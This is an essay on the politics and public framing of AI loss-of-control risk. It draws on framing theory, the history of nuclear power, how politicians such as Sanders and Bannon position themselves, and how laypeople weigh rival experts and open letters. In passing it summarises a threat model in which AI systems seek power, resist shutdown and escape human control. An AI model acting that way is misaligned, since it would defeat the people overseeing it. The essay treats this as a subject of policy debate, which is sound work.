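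A frame can change people's choices without changing any facts. Entman cites an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% chose the certain option. Another group was given the same choice in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die for certain under one programme, and that the other gave a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

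A frame's omissions matter at least as much as its contents. Before the Gulf War of 1991, according to Entman, American news coverage presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions first and probably war later. No prominent politician argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so reporters didn't consider it newsworthy. As a result, it gained few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to take it up. Frames don't influence everyone, though. Entman notes that someone with strong views on civil liberties might reject compulsory AIDS testing even if a pollster presented it purely as a matter of public health.

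Politicians also have to consider which party an issue will help. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*, Petrocik (1996) argues that candidates emphasise the issues on which voters already trust their party more. American voters have tended to trust Democrats more on pensions and health care, and Republicans more on defence and crime. On this theory, a campaign wins mainly by getting voters to think about the issues that favour its party, which is easier than changing their minds about the others. A party can also gain a temporary advantage on an issue when something goes wrong while its opponents are in office, as the Republicans did in 1980, when inflation was high under Jimmy Carter.

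Neither party has a record of keeping machines under control, so voters have no reason to trust either one to do it. A politician who takes up AI risk therefore has a good reason to present it as a problem their party is already trusted to handle.

### How nuclear power changed categories

The best-known study of a technology going through this process is *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani. They followed coverage of nuclear power from 1945 to the late 1980s in television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns, and grouped it into "packages", each with a central idea and its own slogans and images.

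Supporters of nuclear power used two of these packages, "progress" and "energy independence". Opponents had more. "Public accountability" was the charge that the industry hid its mistakes and answered to nobody, and "not cost effective" was the argument that the power was too expensive. "Soft paths" was an argument for a less wasteful way of life, with smaller sources of energy. "Runaway" was the view that humans had released something they could no longer control. Others saw a "devil's bargain", with real benefits now and terrible harm later.

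The view of nuclear power as progress had almost no competition at first, and it appealed to people with very different politics. Del Pero (2015) points out in *‘We Are All Harrisburg’*, a history of the Three Mile Island accident, that even the radical Students for a Democratic Society praised nuclear energy in 1962, hoping it could help break up "monster cities" into smaller communities. Early opponents rarely mentioned safety and objected instead to things like a reactor on the scenic harbour at Bodega Bay in California. When a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, the national press hardly noticed.

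The framing of nuclear power changed in the 1970s. After the 1973 oil shock, Richard Nixon promoted it as a way to achieve energy independence. But according to Del Pero, Americans had become more worried about the environment and much less willing to leave decisions to experts. They also had a specific reason for distrust, because the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from it. In 1974, Congress gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator. Opponents delayed or stopped many plants in the courts and at the ballot box, and Del Pero describes coalitions against them that crossed the usual political lines.

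After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, public accountability and runaway technology became the main ways of understanding nuclear power, according to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, by the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet. *Time* magazine put the plant on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened both views. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration revived the energy independence argument for nuclear power, but after the attacks of 11 September that year people started to see reactors as terrorist targets. Later in the decade supporters presented nuclear power as a source of electricity without carbon emissions.

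The price of oil, people's trust in experts and the number of famous accidents all changed in those fifty years, while the physics of a reactor scarcely did. Gamson and Modigliani's history shows that a technology can start out in a category that nearly everyone likes and end up in several others. It doesn't prove that the frames changed people's minds, because they treated news coverage and public opinion as two parallel systems.

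The argument about loss of control most resembles the "runaway" frame, while much of the present criticism of AI companies resembles the "public accountability" frame. After Three Mile Island, reporters could use both frames at once, because the plant had been badly run and had also gone out of control. But the two frames lead to different policies. People who think managers are hiding mistakes want honest managers and a stricter regulator. Both remedies appeal less to people who think nobody can control the technology.

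### Seven categories people have tried on AI

The table matches each category to the six steps of the loss-of-control argument: training rather than programming (1), unintended goals (2), long-range planning (3), power-seeking (4), deployment anyway (5) and a mistake nobody can undo (6).

| Category | Steps it covers | Steps it leaves out | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | 5, and part of 2 | 1, 3, 4, 6 | Tests before sale, warnings, liability, recalls |
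| Environmental precaution | 6, and part of 2 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | No development until someone shows that it is safe |
| Arms control | 6, and the race in 5 | 1 to 4 | A treaty, with inspections |
| Competition with China | The race in 5 | All the others | Faster development, limits on exporting chips |
| Corporate power | 5 | 1 to 4, and 6 | Breaking up companies, public control |
| Jobs | 3 | All the others | Income support, retraining, taxes on automation |
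| Religious or humanist defence of the human | The outcome in 6 | 1 to 5 | Limits on what machines may do or replace |

None of the seven categories covers step 1 or step 4. Older dangers mostly come from malice, carelessness or accidents, and politicians have long experience with all of these. They have no experience with a system that seeks power to finish a job when nobody wanted or instructed it to.

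**Product safety.** Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, co-sponsors a bill to ban companies from offering AI companions to minors. Inquisitr's *Bernie Sanders On AI* (2025) reports that the bill would also make companies criminally liable if the companions they offer to minors produce explicit content or encourage self-harm. Britt had met parents who told her that chatbots isolated their children and talked to them about suicide. A legislator can understand this quickly because there is a victim, a product and a company that sold it. The companies presumably didn't intend the harm, which is a small part of step 2. But the bill assumes that a company can withdraw a bad product, and legislators can vote for it without believing that chatbots make plans.

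Under the principle of environmental precaution, people who want to do something irreversible must first show that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, applied this principle in October 2025 when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be safe and controllable. A supporter doesn't have to be sure of steps 3 and 4, because the developers have to prove safety. But a listener who thinks engineers write AI line by line will assume the developers could do that easily.

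Most of the environmental politics of AI is about data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has said that lawmakers should consider a moratorium on new ones. In September 2026 the House of Representatives was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from higher energy costs, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Someone who opposes a data centre because of their electricity bill may not accept any of the six steps, yet a moratorium would probably slow AI more than many AI safety laws would.

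Sanders uses the category of corporate power more than any other. In *Who Should be in Charge of the Transformation into an AI World?* (2025), he names Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel, and asks whether Americans are comfortable with such men shaping the future without democratic oversight. He also mentions a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could take control of the planet from humans, but he doesn't explain how. His readers already know that rich companies sometimes sell dangerous things, so step 5 is easy for them.

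The remedy is less certain to help. Sanders has said that leading AI companies such as OpenAI should be broken up (*Sanders warns AI spells 'crazy' implications for warfare and humanity*, Colorado Politics, 2025). If companies deploy unsafe systems because their rivals are about to do so, splitting one large company into four could make step 5 more likely. But Sanders explained that by breaking them up he meant designing the technology to benefit ordinary people, so he may not have meant splitting them into smaller companies.

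A report that Sanders released in autumn 2025 estimated that AI, automation and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 64% of accountants and 89% of fast-food workers. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that found AI could replace more than 11% of jobs. With about 160 million Americans in work, that would be about 18 million jobs. The gap between these forecasts shows that job loss, though a familiar political category, can be as uncertain as an unfamiliar one.

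The jobs category covers step 3, because a machine has to carry out long tasks before it can replace an accountant. The rest of the category almost contradicts the loss-of-control argument, because an employer only replaces workers with AI that does what the employer wants. Workers therefore have reason to worry about their jobs even if every AI system is perfectly obedient, and retraining them would do nothing about a system that disobeys.

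Some people defend human control over AI on religious or humanist grounds. Pope Leo XIV told cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI, after Leo XIII, who wrote about workers in the industrial revolution. The Future of Life Institute's 33 "pro-human" principles, published in March 2026, include keeping humans in charge of AI. People who hold this view already accept the conclusion of the argument about AI risk, so they don't need the technical explanation of how AI could cause harm. Many would object to a machine that raised children or governed a country even if it did so well. Religious language has also appeared on the other side. Sanders quotes Thiel, the investor who co-founded the software company Palantir, calling people who want to regulate AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

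### What it would mean to win an AI race

Arms control and competition with China are both responses to a hostile state that wants a powerful weapon. Hawks want to build it first, and supporters of arms control want both sides to agree not to build it. Both groups assume that whoever has the weapon will control it. In the loss-of-control argument, a superintelligence endangers everyone, including the country that builds it.

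A simple example shows how much this changes. Suppose two countries could each build a superintelligence, and score the results for one of them. It gets +10 if it ends up with a system it controls, −10 if its rival does, 0 if nobody builds one and −100 if the builder loses control. If both countries race, each has an even chance of finishing first. These are the average scores:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
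|---|---|---|
| The system always obeys: build | +10 | 0 |
| The system always obeys: hold back | 0 | −10 |
| 20% chance of losing control: build | −12 | −20 |
| 20% chance of losing control: hold back | 0 | −28 |

If an AI system always obeys the country that builds it, each country does better by building it, whatever its rival does. Each would then be tempted to break a treaty against building it, which is the usual problem with arms control. If there is a 20% chance of losing control of the system, each country does best by doing what its rival does. When the rival holds back, building alone would leave a country worse off than holding back too. Both countries would then want to keep a treaty, as long as each could check that the other was complying.

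House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September 2026 that the United States couldn't put a moratorium on AI because China would overtake it. The example partly supports him. If China builds anyway, racing scores better than holding back (−20 against −28). But these scores assume that a race is no more dangerous than careful work by one country. If haste raises the chance of losing control from 20% to 30%, racing scores −30, and holding back becomes slightly better.

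The numbers are invented, but they help show where hawks and treaty supporters disagree. At these scores, building without a rival stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing control passes about 9%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% is in an ordinary arms race and has good reason to want to win it. Values matter as well. Someone who scores a Chinese victory at −90, nearly as bad as losing control, should keep racing against a rival that won't stop, even if haste raises the risk to 80%.

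Arms control also fits AI poorly in some practical ways. Inspectors can count missiles, and a missile does nothing until someone launches it. Private companies build most advanced AI, and the same data centres run both the dangerous systems and ordinary products. The comparison is still useful because it shows that rivals have cooperated against a danger neither wanted. During the cold war, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline because both feared starting a war by mistake.

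### How left and right can each reach both conclusions

Parties mostly disagree about who should have power over whom: governments over companies, employers over workers, or one country over another. The loss-of-control argument is about power passing to AI systems instead of to any of these groups. A person's existing politics therefore gives them reasons both to worry about it and to dismiss it.

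Republicans usually prefer innovation to regulation. In November 2025 Donald Trump warned that "overregulation" by the states threatened the growth AI was bringing, and asked for a single federal standard, Colorado Politics reports. But Britt, also a Republican, wants criminal penalties for AI companies. The two sides have also swapped their usual positions on federal power. Conservatives often defend states' rights against Washington, but Trump wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI, while Bowden describes progressives arguing that states must be free to do so.

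People on the left who distrust business may want strict control of AI, or may suspect that talk of extinction serves the industry. The left also has a tradition of optimism about technology. A socialist who expects machines to shorten the working week could want AI sooner, as the student radicals of 1962 wanted nuclear power.

Concern for national security can also be a reason either to pursue powerful AI or to be wary of it. One hawk might say that the country must have the most powerful technology before its enemies do, while another might refuse to put anything in charge of the country's defences that its generals can't command. A Democrat might support a treaty out of a general preference for disarmament, or support limits on selling chips to China, as Joe Biden's administration did from 2022.

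Distrust of government can also make people who are worried about AI reluctant to regulate it. A contributor to the conservative outlet Blaze Media describes himself as a free-market advocate who has opposed Bernie Sanders on nearly everything, including health care and climate policy. In *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, he shares Sanders's alarm about technology billionaires, lost jobs and threats to privacy. But he is reluctant to call for new regulation, and worries that officials would use it to build their own political standards into AI. He concedes that neither the market nor Congress can responsibly ignore the problem. A progressive who distrusts the Trump administration might similarly worry about letting it decide which companies may train AI.

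### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

Sanders and Steve Bannon, a nationalist who once advised Trump in the White House, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, which nearly 300 people attended. WKAR lists religious leaders and child safety advocates among the attendees, including parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Almost every category in the table had a representative there.

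Sanders talked about AI becoming smarter than humans and escaping their control. He announced a bill with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, to permanently ban the development of superintelligence. He also hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI when they met the following week. He said that if company leaders admit they are losing control of their products, society shouldn't let them keep improving those products.

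Bannon called AI the defining issue of the time, but began by distancing himself from the people most worried about extinction, saying, "We're not doomers." He complained that technology leaders were arrogant and that the public didn't trust them. He wanted to restrict any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China and to send home every Chinese national in an American AI laboratory.

These proposals would conflict. Sanders's treaty would need Americans and Chinese to share enough information to check each other's compliance, while Bannon wants them to share less. Sending Chinese researchers home makes sense if the main danger is that China will steal the technology, but it does little about a system that its American owners can't control. They agree most clearly in their distrust of the people who run AI companies. That is enough to draw a large audience, but it doesn't settle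 whether AI could escape human control.

Issue ownership helps to explain why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon describe AI risk differently. Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, and Bannon has spent much of his on China and the border. Each emphasised the part of this new problem on which his supporters already trust him. That doesn't make either insincere, since a politician can believe in a danger and still describe it in the way that suits him best.

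The alliance can still be useful, because legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons. Bannon had signed the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, and *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. An alliance like this can probably agree on stopping something more easily than on what should happen afterwards. Its members can support a ban if they share an objection, but to agree on a treaty or a new regulator they must decide how to treat China and how much power to give the government.

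The right was also divided. The day before the assembly, Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day, his former adviser asked for curbs on the industry.

### The view that AI is ordinary politics

Many people think AI fits existing political categories well. They see companies making a product for profit, which helps some people and hurts others, and governments already have tools for that. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, said in 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and monopoly apply to a company whether or not it uses AI.

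Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller version in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but over decades, while people adapted. They expect humans to keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also think policies designed to prevent superintelligence could do harm. If governments let only a few trusted companies build advanced AI, those companies would gain power, and society would have fewer ways to recover when one made a mistake.

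From this point of view, calling AI exceptional is itself a political move. In *Security* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described how such moves work. Leaders who persuade an audience that something threatens its survival can take the matter out of normal debate and justify measures that people would otherwise reject. Anyone who says that AI could kill everyone is asking for that risk to take priority over bias, wages and privacy, and perhaps for a small group of experts to make the decisions.

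The history of nuclear power offers some support. Del Pero argues that its early supporters took it out of politics by presenting it as inevitable progress that experts could manage. That kept awkward questions about cost and safety out of public debate for years. But nuclear power was also an ordinary industry. Companies and unions connected with it spent more than $600 million on lobbying in the decade to about 2010, according to Big Think. One commission both promoted and policed the industry, and that problem also had an ordinary solution, which was to create a separate regulator.

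Insisting that AI is normal is also political, because it favours people who are content with existing laws. Nuclear power shows the limits of ordinary tools such as insurance and liability. Insurers declined to cover private nuclear plants, so in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability to $560 million and left taxpayers responsible for the rest. A company that won't have to pay the full cost of a disaster has less reason to prevent one, and the problem is much worse if the disaster could be permanent.

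The disagreement is largely about whether people can always correct a bad AI system. If they can, then courts, inspectors and voters can learn from each failure, as they have with cars and medicines, and it makes sense to begin with the harms that have already happened. If some failures are permanent, governments have to act before anyone is hurt. They could do so by refusing licenses, as regulators already do for medicines and reactors they consider unsafe. But to justify refusing an AI system, a regulator would have to explain why the system might seek power and why nobody could switch it off, and none of the familiar political categories provides that explanation.

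## Judging the speaker when the argument cannot be checked

A voter who can't fit an argument into a familiar category and has no time to follow it can still ask who is making it. A patient who can't read a heart scan asks whether the cardiologist is any good, because that is much easier to find out. With AI, people ask whether Geoffrey Hinton is worried instead of asking why a system would resist shutdown. Substituting the easier question works only if its answer is a decent guide to the harder one. It often is in medicine, where most cardiologists would read the scan the same way, but leading AI scientists disagree.

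### When it makes sense to take someone's word

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) defended relying on experts. He listed beliefs he held without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, and that nuclear power plants were not safe enough. He could imagine checking any one of them, but not all of them.

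Suppose A has good evidence for a claim. B has none, but has good reasons to think A has done the necessary work. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B could never understand A's evidence. These reasons are unusual because they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. The evidence that smoking causes cancer is no stronger after a smoker hears about it from a doctor. If B trusts C, who trusts A, someone at the end of the chain must still have the evidence.

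Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for yourself, because people who insist on judging everything independently end up with crude and untested beliefs. But he admits in a footnote that he hasn't solved the problem of what a patient should do when doctors disagree. He insists only that the patient shouldn't read up on the illness and make a diagnosis alone.

The public is in that patient's position on AI. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio think AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two rival experts, and described five kinds of evidence that might help.

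### Goldman's five kinds of evidence, applied to AI

A novice can start with the experts' arguments. Many of an expert's statements are "esoteric", meaning that only other experts can tell whether they are true, but Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from watching a debate. If one expert answers every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence, because a coached witness can give them too.

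Checking whether a speaker has answers ready doesn't help much in the debate over AI risk, since Bengio and LeCun both do. LeCun wrote in 2024 that nobody yet had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared urgent work on controlling superhuman AI to an attempt in 1925 to make long-distance jet airliners safe. Bengio usually replies that nobody knows how much time there is, so people should prepare early. A layperson can't judge LeCun's claim about cats, but can ask whether jets are a fair comparison, given that engineers made them safer by studying crashes.

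Goldman's second kind of evidence is agreement from other experts, and he uses probability to show when it counts. One expert's belief in a claim is evidence to the extent that this ratio is above 1:

P(X believes it, given that it is true) ÷ P(X believes it, given that it is false)

When a second expert agrees, the listener multiplies by another ratio:

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

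If a second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second expert's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and each expert is twice as likely to believe it if it is true than if it is false. One expert's belief raises the chance to 18%, and five experts who reached their views separately raise it to 78%. If the other four just follow the first, it stays at 18%. Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group of followers.

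Hinton and Bengio's agreement is probably stronger evidence than one expert's opinion but weaker than agreement between two independent experts. They have known each other for decades, had access to the same arguments, and went public with their fears about AI within weeks of each other in 2023. LeCun, who worked under Hinton as a young researcher, has much of the same background but disagrees with them about the danger, so the background alone doesn't determine what someone concludes.

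Credentials are the third kind, because they show what other experts think of someone. All three men have the Turing Award, and Hinton also won a Nobel Prize in 2024. But they earned these honours for showing how machines can learn, which bears mostly on steps 1 and 2 of the loss-of-control argument, and not on step 5, which is about what company boards will do. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has carried out a long and systematic inquiry into the question. By that test, the experts on loss of control are people who have studied it for years. Most of them took it up because they were already worried, so their concern is weaker evidence than it would be if they had started out neutral. But self-selected experts can still be right, as were the epidemiologists who spent their careers preparing for a pandemic.

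The fourth kind is evidence about interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025 and then started a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if people think language models are a dead end. Bengio leads a nonprofit that builds safer AI with donors' money, so he gains if donors think AI is dangerous. Hinton left Google in 2023 and probably has the least at stake. He and Bengio have also concluded that their life's work may be a terrible danger, which people don't usually want to believe.

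Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only astronomers can now work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Novices can therefore look for old predictions that they can now check. In January 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were getting such questions right. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. In 2023, Hinton said he had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

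These records show that both men can misjudge the pace of AI, in either direction. Neither can have a track record of predicting extinction. If Hinton is right, everyone will be able to check his claim only when it is too late to use the answer.

Some philosophers doubt that this kind of checking works. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from psychological evidence that experts have much the same biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty aren't much more likely to be true than novices' are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, argues for giving up the problem altogether. These criticisms apply much better to a forecast about extinction than to a fact about engineering. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun agree with step 1, that developers train these systems rather than program them, and a layperson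 can safely take their word for it.

### Four public statements, 2023 to 2026

Hardly anyone compares experts as carefully as Goldman recommends. Campaigners have made the comparison easier by collecting experts' signatures, and four of these collections have been especially prominent.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the companies wouldn't agree to it. The letter also called for new regulators, audits, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Bengio signed it, as did Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, but the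 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw existing products.

No major company paused after the letter. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who signed the letter, says he supported it to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. By that measure it did well. The institute notes that the European Union had since strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. But another signatory, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained that there had been "lots of photo opportunities" and no new laws. The letter also may not have caused the hearings, because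 ChatGPT was only a few months old and politicians already had reason to ask about it.

The second statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. This time the company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not. The signatories requested no particular policy. In July, seven companies gave the White House voluntary safety commitments, and in November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, while the companies continued to build larger models.

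The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made a much more definite request. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Hinton, Bengio and eight Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon signed, and so did Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Some researchers at the leading AI companies signed, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei didn't, and the companies did not stop. By September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed bans, but neither was law.

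Employees of AI companies wrote the fourth statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" it. They wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

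The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Washington's response was mixed. Seven weeks later, Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, while Bernie Sanders was proposing a ban.

People who signed the same statement could still disagree about a lot:

| Statement | What signatories could still disagree about |
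|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Whether to worry most about propaganda, lost jobs or loss of control |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | How AI could cause extinction, how likely it is, and what to do |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Whether superintelligence is close, and what the main harm would be |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Whether anyone should slow down now |

### Why the 2023 extinction statement was one sentence long

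The extinction statement has 22 words. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) points out that its preamble was more than twice as long. In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety explains that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and also knows that everyone else does. A researcher who was privately worried about extinction might have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish. After seeing that Hinton and Altman had both signed, the same researcher could raise the concern with colleagues, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

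The pause letter was much longer, which gave people more to object to. As evidence of AI's risks, it cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, and both women then attacked the letter. Altman complained in April 2023 that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. A month later he signed the single sentence, which contained no technical details and did not call for a pause. People could sign it whether they wanted strict regulation or hoped to avoid it.

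The Center for AI Safety left out all six steps of the argument to get this agreement, and gave no probability or date. The omission makes the signatures harder to interpret, because people can fear extinction from AI for different reasons. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that "doom" can mean people using AI to design biological weapons, as well as AI systems escaping human control. If a biologist signed because of engineered pandemics, that signature is not evidence for step 4. The statement mainly offers two of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, agreement and credentials. It contains no arguments to check, and readers can't tell which signatories reached their views independently.

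Even so, the list is very useful to campaigners. García Martínez, who briefs British lawmakers, says that if she opens with the claim that AI poses an extinction risk, they ask "How so?" and she has to prove it without any authority of her own. If she opens with the 2023 statement and its list of signatories, they scan the names, and some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates."

Gates is not an AI scientist, and the Center for AI Safety lists him under "Other Notable Figures". His name probably impresses lawmakers because they recognise it. The names on the list get García Martínez enough attention to begin a long explanation. She tells surprised lawmakers that she was surprised too and asked herself what was driving the concern, and then she starts to explain how developers make AI.

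A list of signatories doesn't show who declined to sign. A lawmaker who sees Hinton's and Bengio's names could easily assume that every leading AI scientist agrees with them. To be fair, an adviser could add a sentence saying that LeCun disagrees.

### The objection that company leaders are advertising

Many people have wondered why company leaders would warn that their own products might kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day as the statement, asked in its headline whether it was a marketing ploy. The warning could work as marketing because a customer may think that AI powerful enough to end civilisation can certainly handle routine work such as writing reports.

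Others think the aim is to influence regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. He starts with a December 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York, where American cigarette executives decided to respond to evidence that smoking was harmful by asking for more research. Other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies do the reverse by drawing attention to enormous future dangers so that present ones look small.

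Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act, a law about documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Executives including Musk then signed the pause letter but did not pause. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had repeated the extinction statement in a speech, and she went on to praise the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the act. He doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson had made a similar charge in 2023. Sætra and Danaher quote her describing the extinction statement as an attempt at "slowing/misdirecting/perverting" the same law.

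In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Critics called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, because large companies can usually afford licences more easily than new competitors. *Time* reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. A company's request can also serve both safety and profit. Willison reports that Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which competitors train cheap models on the output of expensive ones. A crackdown could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, and it would also protect Anthropic's business.

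Kayser-Bril's case has weaknesses. Only a small minority of those who signed the pause letter were executives, and the heads of the three leading companies didn't sign it. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, with extra duties for the makers of the most powerful models, so any attempt to distract Europe only partly succeeded. Kayser-Bril also notes that even the nuclear industry never tried to benefit from warning about catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how radical the AI companies' strategy is, but it could also mean that such warnings are bad for business.

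If the objection is right that Altman would warn about extinction whether or not the danger was real, Goldman's ratio for his warning is 1, and a listener should ignore it. That removes one piece of evidence for the danger but provides none against it. A listener should also ignore an executive who says AI is safe, since most executives would say so whether or not it was.

### How good the replies are

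When critics claim that the warnings are only advertising, campaigners usually reply first that people without a financial interest are worried too. García Martínez tells sceptical lawmakers about Bengio, and about Hinton, who gave up his job at Google. This is a good reply, but Goldman points out that a whole field can be biased, for example when its members exaggerate their findings to attract funding, and that outsiders find this hard to detect. AI safety researchers get more money when people think AI is dangerous, though a professor's interest in grants is much smaller than an executive's interest in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

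They also mention employees who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. He didn't know that OpenAI would later drop the condition. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that received over 110 million views. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

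Axios reported that some people dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. That motive is hard to rule out for Hubinger, who still works there, though a marketing campaign would probably not admit that there was no plan. It doesn't explain Coxon and Kokotajlo well, since they had left. People who give up a fortune for their beliefs almost certainly hold them sincerely, but they can still be wrong. The public also hears much more about employees who resign in alarm than about those who think the risk is small and stay.

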